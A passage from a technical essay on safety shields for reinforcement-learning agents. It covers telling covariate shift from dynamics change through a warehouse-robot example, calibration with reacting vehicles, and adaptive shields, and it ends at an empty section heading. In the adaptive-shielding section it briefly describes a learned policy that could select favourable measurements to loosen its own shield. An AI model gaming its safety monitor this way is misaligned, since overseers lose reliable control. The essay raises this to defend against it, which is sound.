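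Outcomes can be compared only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution that weights each input in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p is its frequency in the old data and q its frequency in the new. An input rare in either dataset gets little weight. They then move from the old data to the new in three steps. They change the input distribution from the old one to the shared one, then change the law relating outcomes to inputs, and then change the input distribution from the shared one to the new one.

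The method gives the following results for the robot's slip rate, with the recorded rates as the old law and the true rates as the new one.

| Source of the rise in slips | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| From the old mix of routes to the shared mix, at the old slip rates | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| From the old slip rates to the new ones, on the shared mix | 0.003 | 0.180 |
| From the shared mix to the new mix, at the new slip rates | 0.081 | 0.000 |
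| Total | 0.084 | 0.180 |

The method correctly attributes about 97% of the rise in case one to the mix of routes, and the whole rise in case two to the slip rates. The shared mix gives the shortcut a weight of less than 1%, so its eight lucky crossings have little influence.

But the answer for case one would be the same if the shortcut had been dry until someone spilled oil on it after the eighth crossing. The 0.081 measures slips on crossings with little earlier data, whether or not the floor changed. Covariate shift is a reasonable default explanation, since a change of route is enough to produce that number, but the data do not rule out a change in the floor.

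### When one state contains two floors

So far, the shield has treated the two routes as different states. Engineers often merge states to make a model smaller, but merging them carelessly can make a covariate shift look exactly like a dynamics change.

Let z be a group of states that the shield treats as one. For a policy with visitation distribution d, the probability that a step starts in z with action a and ends in another group z' is the sum of d(s,a) × P(z'|s,a) over the states s in z. Here P(z'|s,a) is the true probability of moving from s into any state in z'. Dividing by the probability of starting in z with action a gives the law that the shield sees:

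P(z'|z,a) = Σ w(s) × P(z'|s,a), where w(s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(u,a).

Both sums run over the states in z. The merged law is an average of the true laws, with weights that come from the policy, so a new policy can change the merged law while every true law stays the same.

If the shield merges the two entrances, the merged slip rate is the robot's overall slip rate. In case one, this rises from 0.021 to 0.104, which is above the threshold of 0.10 even though the floors have not changed. The merged rate exceeds the threshold when the shortcut accounts for more than about 29% of crossings.

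An interval shield has the same problem. From 40 slips in 2,008 merged crossings, it would compute an upper bound of about 0.063 and permit fast crossings on both routes. When the policy changes, the true merged rate rises well above that bound. The guarantee that a new policy could do no harm assumed that each state-action pair has a single transition distribution, and the merged pair doesn't have one. More data with the old mix of routes would only narrow the interval around the old average.

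*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that merging states also makes successive outcomes depend on each other. In its example, an agent cannot distinguish states 1 and 2. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to C, while state 2 leads to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise to C. The agent returns from B to state 1 and from C to state 2. If it starts in state 1, it reaches B with probability 0.6 the first time it leaves this pair of states and 0.52 the second time. If the two outcomes were independent, the agent would reach B both times with probability 0.312. The true probability is 0.36, because reaching B the first time returns the agent to state 1, where B is more likely.

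Hoeffding's inequality and similar results assume independence, so they no longer apply directly. Starre and colleagues use a martingale inequality instead, which needs about four times as many observations for the same precision. This can give an accurate estimate of the merged law with the weights in the recorded data, but not of the average when a new policy changes those weights.

### When merging is harmless

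*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets engineers merge states under conditions that rule out this problem. Merged states must have the same available actions and the same safety labels, so the same events count as unsafe in each. For every action, they must also have the same set of possible transition laws to the other groups. If each state has one fixed law per action, those laws are equal. Their average is then the same whatever the weights, so no policy can change it.

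The robot could safely ignore its parcel's colour, for instance, because colour doesn't affect whether it slips. The two entrances fail the last condition because their slip rates differ, at 0.02 and 0.30.

The paper's safety theorem assumes that the merger is valid and that the learned intervals contain the true transition probabilities between groups. Checking a merger from data is again limited by coverage. Suppose the robot's log records the route even though the shield ignores it. The engineers could compare 40 slips in 2,000 aisle crossings with none in eight shortcut crossings. At a slip rate of 0.02, the probability of eight crossings without a slip is about 0.85, so the engineers would see no reason in the log to keep the routes separate. They would have to know from the floors themselves that the routes differ, or collect more shortcut crossings before merging them.

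A looser condition allows small differences. Starre and colleagues study groups of states in which the probability of moving to any other group differs by at most η between states. A change of policy can then change the merged probability by at most η. For example, if the engineers merged the aisle with a second aisle whose slip rate was 0.03, the merged probability could change by at most 0.01, and they could add 0.01 to the upper bound to cover it. For the aisle and the shortcut, η is 0.28, and adding that much to the upper bound would close both routes.

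Small differences can still add up over a long run. Starre and colleagues prove that R-MAX, a standard exploration algorithm, can learn efficiently with such groups, but the loss in guaranteed reward grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon.

### Turning a dynamics change into a covariate shift

The relabelling also works in the other direction. In case two, suppose engineers add the floor's condition to the state, so that "dry aisle" and "polished aisle" become different states with fixed slip rates of 0.02 and 0.20. Polishing the floor now moves the robot from one state to the other. The dynamics change has become a covariate shift, although the cleaner caused it and not the policy.

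The formula for merged states also applies here. A shield that cannot detect the polish merges dry and polished floors into one state, and the weights are the shares of crossings made on each. The only difference from the merged routes is that the cleaner controls the weights. Cai and colleagues similarly list unrecorded factors among the causes of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and suggest looking for extra inputs that make the relation stable again.

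The new state description is complete only if its transition law also includes the probability that someone polishes the floor. If the cleaner did this on a fixed schedule or with a fixed probability, the law would stay the same even when the floor changed. Wibowo and colleagues make a similar distinction with moving obstacles. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule change the scene but not the dynamics. The dynamics change if the obstacles start moving two cells per step.

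Adding the floor condition to the state helps only if the robot can observe it, through a source such as a gloss sensor or the cleaner's log. An interval shield would then have no records of fast crossings on a polished floor, so its upper bound on the probability of a slip there would be 1, and it would block those crossings from the first day. The shield can handle an unfamiliar state, although it did not detect the polish when the floor condition was hidden. If nothing measures the condition, the robot can infer it only from slips, and the engineers must again test for a change in the aisle.

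Richer states also leave less data for each state. If the engineers recorded ten floor conditions and the 2,000 aisle crossings were spread evenly over them, each condition would have 200 crossings. With the same 2% slip rate, the Hoeffding upper bound would rise from 0.064 to about 0.16, and the shield would block fast crossings in the aisle under every condition.

### When other agents react

Other agents can make the environment depend on the policy even if the floors never change. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift and study it with a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal without hitting other moving vehicles. A neural network predicts where the others will go, and a planner keeps the vehicle at least a certain distance from each predicted position.

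Conformal prediction sets this distance from past prediction errors. For instance, if the engineers accept a 15% error rate, the distance should cover the prediction error in about 85% of new runs. But they measured the past errors while the vehicle was driving without a safety margin. Once it keeps its distance, the others respond differently, and the old errors may no longer reflect how large the new ones will be.

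Binny and Dixit's solution is to recalibrate repeatedly:

1. Drive with the current margin and record a set of runs.
2. Measure the largest prediction error in each run, separately for each number of steps ahead, and compute a new margin from these errors.
3. Move most of the way from the old margin to the new one, which damps sudden changes.
4. Repeat until the margin hardly changes.

Binny and Dixit prove that this process converges if the feedback is weak enough. One constant limits how much the margin changes when the vehicles' behaviour changes, and another limits how much their behaviour changes when the margin changes. If the product of the two constants is below 1, each round brings the margin and behaviour closer to a single stable pair, where the safety guarantee applies. Binny and Dixit justify the assumption about behaviour for planners that respond smoothly, without abrupt switches,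 but do not measure either constant in their simulations.

The experiments compared the method with driving without a margin and with a single calibration on the same total number of runs. They also tested a version that retrains the prediction network in every round. "Missed positions" are cases where another vehicle's true position was outside the predicted region. The target was at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

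| Vehicles | Method | Runs with a collision | Missed positions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | 43.00% | – | 57.00% |
| Two | One calibration | 0.00% | 0.30% | 90.50% |
| Two | Repeated calibration | 0.50% | 12.35% | 96.50% |
| Two | Repeated, with retraining | 1.50% | 4.10% | 97.00% |
| Three | No margin | 35.17% | – | 24.50% |
| Three | One calibration | 2.33% | 40.40% | 88.50% |
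| Three | Repeated calibration | 1.00% | 11.03% | 87.50% |
| Three | Repeated, with retraining | 0.00% | 7.10% | 97.00% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the margin far too large, and some runs deadlocked. With three, it made the margin too small, and the error rate was four times the target. Other agents' reactions can therefore make an old calibration either unsafe or too cautious.

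Repeated calibration brought the error rate close to the target in both settings, though with three vehicles it stayed slightly above 10% unless the network was also retrained. When Binny and Dixit ran the version without retraining past its stopping point, the margins for three vehicles started to change again. They interpret this as an unstable fixed point, which suggests that the convergence condition did not hold there.

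The method also requires runs with margins that are not yet right. In the two-vehicle experiment without retraining, the collision rate was initially 42.5%, then 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and finally 0.5%. These collisions are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable with real vehicles.

Whether this counts as covariate shift or dynamics change depends on what the state includes. In the two-vehicle experiment without retraining, the other vehicle follows a fixed planner. If the state includes everything that planner uses, such as both vehicles' recent movements, the transition probabilities from each state stay the same. The new margin only changes which states the vehicles reach, which is a covariate shift. If the state includes only the first vehicle, the other vehicle's reactions look like a dynamics change. With three vehicles, all of them adjust their margins between rounds, so their rules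 of behaviour change too. For each vehicle, that is a dynamics change unless the state also includes the others' current margins.

The same thing could happen in the warehouse without any change to the floors. Suppose the robot brakes when a forklift is ahead of it in the aisle, and then slips on 11% of fast crossings, compared with 1% when the aisle is clear. Forklifts were present on 10% of the recorded crossings, which gives the familiar average of 0.02. When the robot moves some of its traffic to the shortcut, forklift drivers notice that the aisle is quieter and start to use it more. If they are present on 60% of the robot's remaining aisle crossings, the slip rate there rises to

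0.40 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.11 = 0.07,

which is above the interval shield's upper bound of 0.064.

If the shield's state leaves out forklifts, their effect in the aisle would look like a dynamics change, and engineers might look for polish that isn't there. If the state includes them, the data would show more visits to a situation the shield's model already covers. The shield would have 1,800 recorded crossings with a clear aisle and 200 with a forklift ahead, so it could permit fast crossings when the aisle is clear and make the robot creep when a forklift is ahead.

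### Whether the distinction is still useful

These examples support a serious objection to separate tests for the two kinds of change. If a different choice of state can turn either kind into the other, the distinction seems to describe the engineers' model more than the world. Wibowo and colleagues' classification of benchmark tests shows how much this choice matters. They count lighting that is fixed at the start of an episode as part of the initial state, but lighting that changes during it as part of the transition dynamics. They also note that the classification of changes caused by other agents depends on whether the model represents one agent's view or all the agents together.

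The best reply is that a shield needs a state description anyway. Once that is chosen, the transition law for a state-action pair either has or has not changed, provided that the pair has the same law under every policy. This is also what matters for the shield, because its intervals describe that law. If the description leaves out the floor condition, the polish is a dynamics change and the shield's old upper bound for the aisle is wrong. Including the floor condition makes the polish a covariate shift, and the old bound for dry floors is still right.

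The reply fails if the description merges states with different laws, because there is then no single law to test. Engineers can look for signs of this in the log. If a pair has one law, its successive outcomes should be independent of each other and of everything else in the log, such as the previous route or the time of day. In Starre and colleagues' example, the outcomes are correlated, so engineers could detect the merger with enough data. Uncorrelated outcomes don't rule out a merger, however. If the robot chooses its route independently for each crossing, the merged slips are independent too, and engineers could detect the problem only if the log included the route.

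Observed transitions can therefore distinguish covariate shift from dynamics change where the state description is good and there are enough earlier records. The aisle meets both conditions as long as forklifts are either rare or part of the state. The shortcut has too few records. Per-pair tests, such as the separate test for the aisle, apply this distinction but still need both conditions to hold.

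### Probing familiar actions

An agent can sometimes gather the missing evidence by choosing an action whose outcomes it knows well. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying unknown causes to future work, but they give an example of a change that an agent can detect by moving. At first, 70% of episodes begin with the agent on the left, and the camera image is accurate. Later only 30% begin there, but the image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it can't detect the change from its first observations. It can detect the change when it moves, because the image moves the wrong way.

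If the warehouse robot started slipping on the shortcut and the engineers suspected a worn wheel, they could use the aisle as a control, because a worn wheel would also raise the aisle's slip rate to 0.20. They could send the robot through the aisle at full speed. Each clean crossing would multiply the odds against a worn wheel by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, so 23 clean crossings would multiply them by about 106. A slip would divide them by ten. Testing the shortcut instead would show how slippery it is now, but not whether it was less slippery before.

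Clean aisle crossings would rule out a cause that affects the whole warehouse, but the shortcut's eight earlier crossings would still be the only evidence about whether its own floor had changed.

Probing can also keep supplying a test with data after the policy moves elsewhere. If the robot stops using the aisle, the aisle test receives no new data, and the shield could go on permitting fast crossings there long after someone polished the floor. The engineers could require one crossing in 20 to use the aisle. The test needs about 26 aisle crossings on average to detect the polish, so detection would take about 520 crossings in total.

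Probing is dangerous because the evidence it collects consists of slips. With a slip rate of 0.20, 26 crossings include about five slips on average, and spreading the probes over a longer period doesn't reduce that number. The probe is meant to find out whether an action that was safe for 2,000 crossings has become unsafe, so the next crossing may itself be unsafe. Probing is therefore easiest to justify where a slip does little harm, or where the robot would otherwise cross at full speed without testing.

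Engineers could reduce the harm by probing at night with an empty robot, but an empty robot may slip less often than a loaded one. If the shield's state leaves out the load, the estimated slip rate will average over both cases, and repeated crossings without a slip by an empty robot could make a floor seem safe when it is dangerous for a loaded one.

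## Whether the two call for different responses

Once engineers have investigated the cause of a mismatch, they have to decide what to do with the old records. After a covariate shift, the records are still valid, so the natural response is to keep them, collect more data where there are few, and limit how far the policy can change in the meantime. After a dynamics change, the shield has to stop relying on the records of the affected actions. Defenders of a single alarm can reply that the robot should move slowly in both cases and that engineers can decide what to do with the records later.

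### What each wrong response costs

Suppose engineers treat case two as if it were a covariate shift, keeping the 2,000 old aisle crossings and adding the new ones. The interval shield then permits about 605 more fast crossings, with about 121 slips, as in the earlier calculation.

Now suppose they respond to case one as if it were a dynamics change and throw away every record. With no data, the upper bound for the aisle is 1, so the shield blocks fast crossings there although the floor is as safe as ever. At the old slip rate, the shield permits them again after N new crossings, when the estimate plus the Hoeffding half-width is within the threshold:

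0.02 + √(ln 2000 / (2 × N)) ≤ 0.10,

which takes 594 crossings. About 12 of these would end in a slip, no more than in normal operation. The difficulty is that the shield blocks the very crossings it needs. If engineers supervised one fast crossing in every 20, reopening the aisle would take 11,880 crossings, of which 11,286 would be slow.

| | Keep all records and add new ones | Discard all records |
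|---|---|---|
| Case one (new policy) | The aisle stays open and the shortcut stays closed, both correctly | The aisle closes until the robot has made 594 more fast crossings |
| Case two (polished aisle) | The aisle stays open for about 605 more crossings, with 121 slips | The aisle closes at once, correctly |

When one crossing in 20 is supervised, the two mistakes are equally bad if a slip does as much harm as about 93 slow crossings. A slip that drops a carton may well do less harm than that, while one that injures a worker does far more.

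The tighter Clopper–Pearson intervals reduce the harm from one mistake but increase the harm from the other. With them, the shield would reopen the aisle after 150 crossings with three slips, instead of 594. But if engineers pool the data after case two, the aisle stays open for about 1,060 crossings, with some 212 slips. A tighter interval puts the upper bound closer to the estimate, so the new slips have to raise the pooled estimate further before the shield closes the aisle.

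Engineers can avoid both mistakes by discarding a pair's records only when that pair's outcome test raises an alarm. In case one, the aisle test raises no alarm, so they keep the aisle's records. In case two, they discard the aisle's records after about 26 crossings and five slips. A false alarm would still mean losing the records of 594 crossings, but the test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising one.

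### Limiting each change of policy

Keeping the records is not enough if the policy moves to places they barely cover, as in case one. A more careful approach is to limit each change by its worst possible effect. Moving a share x of crossings from the aisle to the shortcut can raise the overall slip rate by at most x, even if all of those crossings end in slips. The overall rate starts at 0.021, so if the engineers want to keep it below 0.05, they can let the policy move 2.9% of crossings. The true rate would then be about 0.029, and the next 1,000 crossings would include about 33 on the shortcut, with ten slips, enough to show that the route is dangerous before the policy moves any further.

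Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the same reasoning for a car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian. The car plans around the pedestrian's predicted path and stays a safe distance outside a tube of radius r around it. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new driving policy changes how far the prediction is off. The rule for the next radius is

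new radius = old quantile + sensitivity × policy change.

The old quantile comes from runs under the current policy. The researchers record the largest prediction error in each run and choose a distance that covers most of them. For a 90% target and 1,000 runs, they take the 939th smallest error rather than the 900th to allow for sampling error. The policy change is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any step. The sensitivity is an upper bound on how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of that difference.

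The rule is circular, because the new policy depends on the new radius. To solve it, the researchers assume a limit on how much the policy changes when the radius changes. Multiplying this limit by the sensitivity gives a single number κ, and the condition becomes

new radius ≥ old quantile + κ × |new radius − old radius|.

If the quantile q is smaller than the old radius r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). If q is larger, the solution is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), provided κ is below 1. Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres, the quantile is 1 metre and κ is 0.25. The next radius is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 metres. The extra 0.2 metres covers whatever the pedestrian might do differently when the car comes closer. If the quantile stays at 1 metre, the radius after that is 1.04 metres.

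This method guarantees safety in every round, provided the first radius is already safe and the planner can find a path that respects each new radius. With 95% confidence over the calibration data, each new policy is safe in at least 90% of runs. Binny and Dixit's repeated calibration guarantees safety only once the margin has settled.

In the pedestrian simulation, the predictor ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The radius settled at about 0.78 metres, and the tube contained the pedestrian's path at least as often as the target required. Recalibrating after each round without the second term made coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and also left coverage near zero.

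In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, and the drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. However, the simpler rules avoided every collision too. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to the change of policy. The radius also settled in a case the convergence proof doesn't cover, since the experiment used κ = 0.6 and the proof needs κ below 1/3.

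A covariate shift can be dangerous even without other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the margin rule to control barrier functions, which are positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller must choose inputs that keep the function from falling too fast, and the margin r here allows for errors in the learned model of the motion. In one of the paper's examples, a margin computed from safe data makes the system unsafe.

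The state in this example is a single number x that must not go below zero, and it starts between 0 and 1. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, the control input. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The old policy always uses u = −0.3, which makes x rise, and every run is safe. The model's errors on these runs are large, with a 90% quantile of about 1.34. A controller that uses this quantile as its margin chooses a positive u whenever x is small, because the model predicts that this will keep x well above zero. Positive inputs actually lower x, so every two-second run ends below zero. The transition law never changed, but the old data contained no errors for positive inputs, and the margin was based on the assumption that they would be no larger than the errors for negative ones.

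Few learned models are as wrong as this one, and the results of the paper's simulations are less dramatic. In a maze of 17 obstacles, the target was for the model's error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. A single calibration achieved 66.8%, repeated calibration without the extra term 87.2%, and the full rule 99.8%. There were no collisions with any of the three. The full rule is therefore cautious, and it can become more cautious over long runs because the worst-case sensitivity grows exponentially with run length.

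### Reweighting the old data

These margins require a limit on how strongly the environment reacts. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by weighting each old observation by a density ratio, as WATCH does. Here the agent can compute the ratio exactly because it has each action's probability under both the old and new policies.

The method also caps this ratio at a number β to limit the new policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β keeps the agent close to the old policy, which must already be safe, and a large one lets it follow the new policy fully. The method tries increasing values of β and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. As a precaution, the estimate includes one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. The expected loss of the chosen policy is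 then at most the limit plus a small term that depends on how much β could change if one observation were different.

In a simulated design task, a language model proposed sequences that had to meet hidden rules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its later proposals broke the rules. The cap kept that share near the chosen limit. When the limit was above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

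Applying the method to the robot's choice of route shows a weakness. In case one, the new policy gives each of the eight shortcut crossings a weight of about 75 and each aisle crossing a weight of about 0.70. With the imaginary slip, the estimated risk is

(40 × 0.70 + 75) / (2,000 × 0.70 + 8 × 75 + 75) ≈ 0.05.

With a limit of 0.10, the method would accept the new policy unchanged, although its true slip rate is 0.104. If two of the eight crossings had ended in a slip, the method would have limited the shortcut's share to about 23%. The theorem guarantees only that the risk stays within the limit on average over all the records that eight crossings could produce, and the risk exceeds the limit for the robot's lucky record. An interval shield would have blocked the shortcut regardless of how the eight crossings had turned out.

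All three papers rely on the old data remaining valid. In the first two, the road user or machine may react to the policy, but the way it reacts must stay the same. Prinster and colleagues state that their method assumes a stationary environment, and suggest recalibrating if the situations the agent meets begin to shift. In case two, the policy does not change, so the policy-change term is zero, every weight is 1, and the methods would keep permitting fast crossings of the polished aisle until new data corrected them.

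### Letting new data outweigh old data

For a dynamics change, the shield needs a way to reduce the influence of old data. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, proposed an early method for interval MDPs. It gives each probability interval a strength n, which is the number of observations the interval counts for. When N new observations arrive, k of them with the outcome in question, each end of the interval moves to

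(n × old value + k) / (n + N).

The method uses the higher of two strength values if the new frequencies lie within the old intervals, and the lower value if they don't. Old data therefore count for less when new data conflict with them.

In the main setup, the strengths start at 5 and 10, and both grow by N after every update, so the distinction fades. After 2,000 aisle crossings, the strengths are 2,005 and 2,010, and the interval for the slip rate is about 0.020 to 0.025. If someone then polishes the floor, the upper end reaches 0.10 only after about 1,500 more crossings and 300 slips. This is slower than pooling the data in the Hoeffding shield.

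The method adapts quickly only if the strengths are capped, as Suilen and colleagues do for changing environments. Suppose the caps are 100 and 200 and the shield updates after every 50 crossings. After the polish, each batch of 50 has about ten slips. The upper end rises from 0.025 to (100 × 0.025 + 10)/150 ≈ 0.083 after the first batch and to 0.122 after the second, so the shield closes the aisle after 100 crossings and about 20 slips.

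The researchers also point out that a conflict can widen an interval as well as change the shield's estimate, so the shield becomes less certain. But with only two outcomes, such as slip and no slip, their formulas move the interval faster and never widen it.

They tested the method on a chain of 30 states. One action moved the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start. A second action reversed these probabilities, and a third had even odds. After a set number of runs, between 100 and 100,000, the researchers swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. They repeated each experiment 100 times. Only the method with linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower ceilings made it adapt faster. It beat point estimates and the learning algorithm UCRL2, which both had similar limits on their old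 data. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee fails once the distribution changes.

This change was easy to notice because the chance of being sent back rose from 0.05 to 0.95 for the action the agent had been using, whereas the polish raises the slip rate from 0.02 to 0.20. The agent also chose other actions on a fifth of its steps to keep learning. The experiment measured how quickly it reached the end of the chain, and there were no unsafe states to avoid.

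A ceiling permanently limits the precision of the shield's estimate, because the shield can retain only a limited amount of data. With a ceiling of 100 and batches of 50, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 250 crossings, however long the robot runs. A Hoeffding interval from 250 crossings would have an upper bound of 0.14, so the shield would have to block fast crossings of the unpolished aisle.

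A longer memory might suit both cases. Suppose the shield uses only the latest 1,000 crossings of each route. In case one, a change of route does not erase the aisle's memory, because it contains only aisle crossings, and the upper bound stays at about 0.08. The shortcut keeps its eight crossings and stays closed. In case two, the upper bound passes 0.10 after about 102 crossings and 20 slips, instead of 605 and 121. This is probably the best single response to both cases, since it needs neither an alarm nor a diagnosis. However, it still allows about four times as many slips as a separate outcome test for the aisle, and its guarantee does not hold while the memory contains crossings from both before and after the polish.

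### Shields that infer the new law

Forgetting old data leaves the shield with little data. Some shields instead start with a family of possible laws and use new data to find out which one applies. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposes doing this with a finite set of models. For each model, engineers prove in advance that a matching set of control rules keeps the system safe. At runtime, the agent may take an action only if the rules of every remaining model permit it. When an observed transition contradicts a model, the agent drops that model, so more actions become available as it learns. In one version of the algorithm, the agent prefers actions likely to rule out more models.

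Suppose the robot's shield has two models, one in which the robot brakes at 4 metres per second squared, for a dry floor, and another in which it brakes at 1, for a polished floor. At first the robot must allow for the longer stopping distance. The first time it brakes at 4, the shield drops the polished-floor model and the robot can drive faster. If someone later polishes the floor, the next braking measurement contradicts the dry-floor model, and no model remains. The method cannot restore a dropped model, so it assumes that the dynamics stay the same throughout a run. The safety proof also requires the initial set to include an accurate model. Without one, the agent may notice the contradiction, but the proof does not guarantee its safety.

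When outcomes are random, a single observation may also be unable to contradict the shield's model. For example, slip rates of 0.02 and 0.20 both allow slips and clean crossings, so one crossing cannot rule out either rate. The shield then needs statistical evidence from repeated crossings.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the finite set with unknown quantities and bounds on them. One example is a train that must stop before a certain point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The controller uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Engineers prove once, with computer assistance, that the controller is safe for all values within the bounds.

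As the train runs, the shield uses noisy measurements to tighten the bounds on θ and φ. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and the strongest braking command is 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, the train is certain to brake at 0.4 metres per second squared or more and needs up to 500 metres to stop. If the measurements tighten the bounds to at least 0.9 for θ and at most 0.05 for φ, the maximum stopping distance falls to 235 metres, and the train can accelerate for longer.

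Each statistical step has a small chance of error, which the shield deducts from a fixed safety budget. When the budget runs out, the bounds no longer change. A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could select the readings that happened to favour a looser shield.

The researchers compared this shield to one with fixed bounds and to an unshielded agent. The table shows average results over three training runs.

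| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, tightening bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, steep changes and precise sensors | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, gentle changes and noisy sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
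| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. This is strong evidence that adapting to an unknown law can recover much of the reward that a fixed shield gives up. But all the environments matched the assumptions of the proofs, so the experiments do not show what happens when those assumptions fail.

The unknown quantities can differ between episodes, because the shield starts each episode with loose bounds. They can also vary along the track in a way the model describes, such as a slope that changes gradually with position. But they must not change over time within an episode, because the shield accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. If rain reduced θ from 0.9 to 0.6 and φ were 0.05, the train would need 364 metres to stop, but the shield would still plan for 235 because measurements taken in the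 rain could not loosen the bound. Feng and colleagues state that the shield has no safety guarantee in an environment that does not match the specification.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* uses a more flexible model but gives up proofs of this kind. Before deployment, the researchers train neural networks, called basis functions, on runs with many different hidden parameters. The prediction for any one environment is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. During a run, the agent fits the weights to the transitions it has seen, which takes little computation because the networks stay fixed. The shield then predicts the result of several candidate actions, subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors, and permits the actions that still look safe. If none do, it takes the one with the best score.

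The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle within a boundary. In training, the researchers drew gravity, friction, mass and two other parameters from a range of 0.3 to 1.7 at the start of each episode. In testing, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The shield, used with a training method that penalised risky actions, achieved one of the best combinations of reward and safety on every task, even though its agent, unlike most of the competing agents, did not have access to the parameters. The researchers ran training three times per method, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

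Unlike the verified shields, this shield was tested outside its training range, but the tested values lie close to that range and vary the same five parameters. The theorem behind the shield assumes that the true next state falls within the predicted margin with high probability, and an unfamiliar environment could break that assumption. The researchers warn of "false confidence" if people trust the shield outside its assumptions, or if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

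The hidden parameters stay fixed within each episode, so the experiments do not test changes partway through an episode, such as someone polishing the floor. The shield can partly adapt to such a change because its margin grows when recent predictions fail, but the fitted weights could lag behind. Suppose a single weight represents friction and falls from 1.0 to 0.4. If the agent fits it to 100 transitions from before the change and 20 from after, all equally informative, the result is 0.9. This is the same pooling mistake as before, and the agent can again avoid it by fitting the weights only to recent transitions or by restarting the fit when an outcome test raises an alarm.

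### Whether an immediate fallback suits both cases

The case for a single response is strongest in the first moments after an alarm, when the robot can creep whatever the cause. But the fallback must itself be safe under the new dynamics, and it may not be. In the train example, the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, and the shield starts braking when the train has just enough room to stop according to the shield's bounds. On wet rails, a train that starts braking 235 metres before the limit runs past it by 129 metres. Braking is the right action, but because the model is outdated, it starts too late to stop the train before the limit. An immediate fallback therefore works better for a system like the warehouse robot, which can creep safely from any state it reaches, than for one with momentum.

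Falling back to a slow speed doesn't settle when the robot may cross fast again. The robot collects no data about slips at speed while it moves slowly, so that decision depends on which old records the engineers trust. The shield would reopen the polished aisle at once if they trusted all of them, and would keep a safe aisle closed if they trusted none. Slowing down can therefore be the first response to both covariate shift and dynamics change, but the two require different decisions about the old records.

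Diagnosis need not delay the fallback, because engineers can do it afterwards from the log. With the alarm set to go off after seven slips in 100 crossings, a typical block in case one has 70 aisle crossings with one slip and 30 shortcut crossings with nine. The aisle crossings alone favour the old slip rate over 0.20 by more than 100,000 to 1, so the engineers can reopen the aisle straight away. In case two, almost all the crossings are in the aisle and about 20 end in a slip. This is overwhelming evidence for the polish, so the engineers can discard the old aisle records and keep the aisle closed.

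A harder objection is that separate responses don't help when the data are consistent with both covariate shift and a dynamics change. Eight earlier crossings of the shortcut can't establish whether the floor changed. But the choice of response hardly matters there, because the interval shield blocks fast crossings with or without those records.

This holds more generally for the Hoeffding shield, which permits no action with fewer than 381 recorded crossings. Whether to keep or discard the records therefore matters only for actions with a long history, which an outcome test also needs. A well-designed test would need only about 82 crossings, with eight slips, to detect even a rise from 0.02 to just over the threshold of 0.10.

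The argument fails for shields that permit actions on little evidence. The point-estimate shield opened the shortcut after eight crossings, and a shield with a neural world model may permit an action in a scene that is new to it. With these shields, a permitted action can produce a mismatch whose cause engineers cannot identify. The safest response is then to treat the action as new. The robot creeps, and the engineers collect fresh crossings under supervision before they let it cross fast again. This discards very little data, because the route has only eight crossings on record.

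## What each kind of safety claim covers

After a mismatch, engineers have to work out which safety claims still hold. A safety claim bounds the probability of an unsafe event, but only for certain policies and transition laws. People often quote the bound without these conditions. For example, "the robot slips on at most 3% of crossings" may describe last month's tests or every policy that the shield permits. A change of route can invalidate the claim if it describes only the tests, but the claim still holds if it covers every permitted policy.

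### Four claims and their scope

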